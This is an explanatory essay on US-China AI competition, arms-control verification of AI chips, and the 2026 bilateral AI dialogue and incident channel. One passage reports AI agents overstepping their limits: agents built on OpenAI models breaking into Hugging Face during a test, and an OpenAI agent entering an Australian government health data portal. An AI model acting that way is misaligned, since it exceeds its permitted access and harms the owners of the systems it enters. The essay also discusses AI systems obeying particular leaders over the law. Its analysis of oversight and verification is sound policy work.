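A settlement would favour whoever held power when the rivals made it. If one side had a 90% chance of winning a war over a stake worth 100, and the war would do 5 worth of damage to each side, the weaker side could get between 5 and 15 in a settlement. Countries without advanced AI would have little to threaten anyone with and might get nothing.

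The same could happen to people inside the strongest countries. If AI systems obeyed particular leaders rather than their countries' laws, those leaders could divide everything among themselves and have the enforcer protect the division for good. The parties could leave culture and ideas open to change if they wanted to. A permanent settlement might stop the kind of competition that makes Hanson's space colonists waste their resources, while preserving the aims of whoever signed it.

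Each side also has a reason to delay signing until it is stronger. At a panel covered by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If American leaders expect their lead to grow and Chinese leaders expect it to shrink, both will want to wait.

### Arms control without an AI enforcer

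Rivals have often limited their weapons without a higher authority to enforce the limits. Each side kept the agreement because it could see the other doing so, and could rearm if the other cheated. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, had strict inspections. American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

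A treaty on AI could apply the same approach to chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines they use to print circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip as it left the factory. They would have more trouble registering the millions already in use, some of which smugglers have taken to China despite American export controls.

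A few hidden chips might matter little at first but more as training methods improve. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips running for 100 days, a country with 5,000 hidden chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same model would need an eighth as much computing, and the hidden chips could train it in 250 days. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to observe than a factory.

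Satellites can find large data centres by their size, cooling equipment and power lines, but can't show what the chips inside are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The chip's owner keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the owner to show which run produced each snapshot.
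4. They repeat small parts of that run to confirm that the record is genuine.

Random checks can be efficient. If a secret run uses 5,000 of a country's one million registered chips, inspecting 600 chips at random gives about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that the run uses. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the country has registered the chips it uses to cheat.

Much of the technology for verifying AI agreements isn't ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent methods that states could eventually combine, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Using several methods helps because a cheater would have to defeat all of them, but a government would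 still be relying for its security on equipment that no hostile state had yet tried to fool.

Even reliable inspections would do little about sabotage with permitted models, which could take very few chips and leave no building to photograph.

### Where the talks stand

So far, the United States and China have talked more about warning each other of AI dangers than about limiting their own AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

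Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's summary of the agreement does not define an incident. Recent events show why a definition is needed. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate.

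Several analysts told VOA what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

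Such a channel could keep an accident from setting off a round of retaliation. It would do little about sabotage that a government had ordered, and a guilty government could use it to claim its attack was an accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced their understanding on military AI, describing it as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The understanding goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question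 of whether one person's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next formal round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place or what it produced. Expectations were modest. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about risk. In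 The Straits Times, Chan calls a grand bargain or AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The two governments also disagree about who should set the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry says in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says dialogue must not drift towards global governance. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

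Rivalry over technology has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The German article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that China has since announced export controls on certain robots and their parts, effective from 29 December. It also reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, reportedly with AI regulation on the agenda. An agreed definition of an incident and a named office at each end of the channel would do more to prevent an accidental conflict than another general promise of human control.
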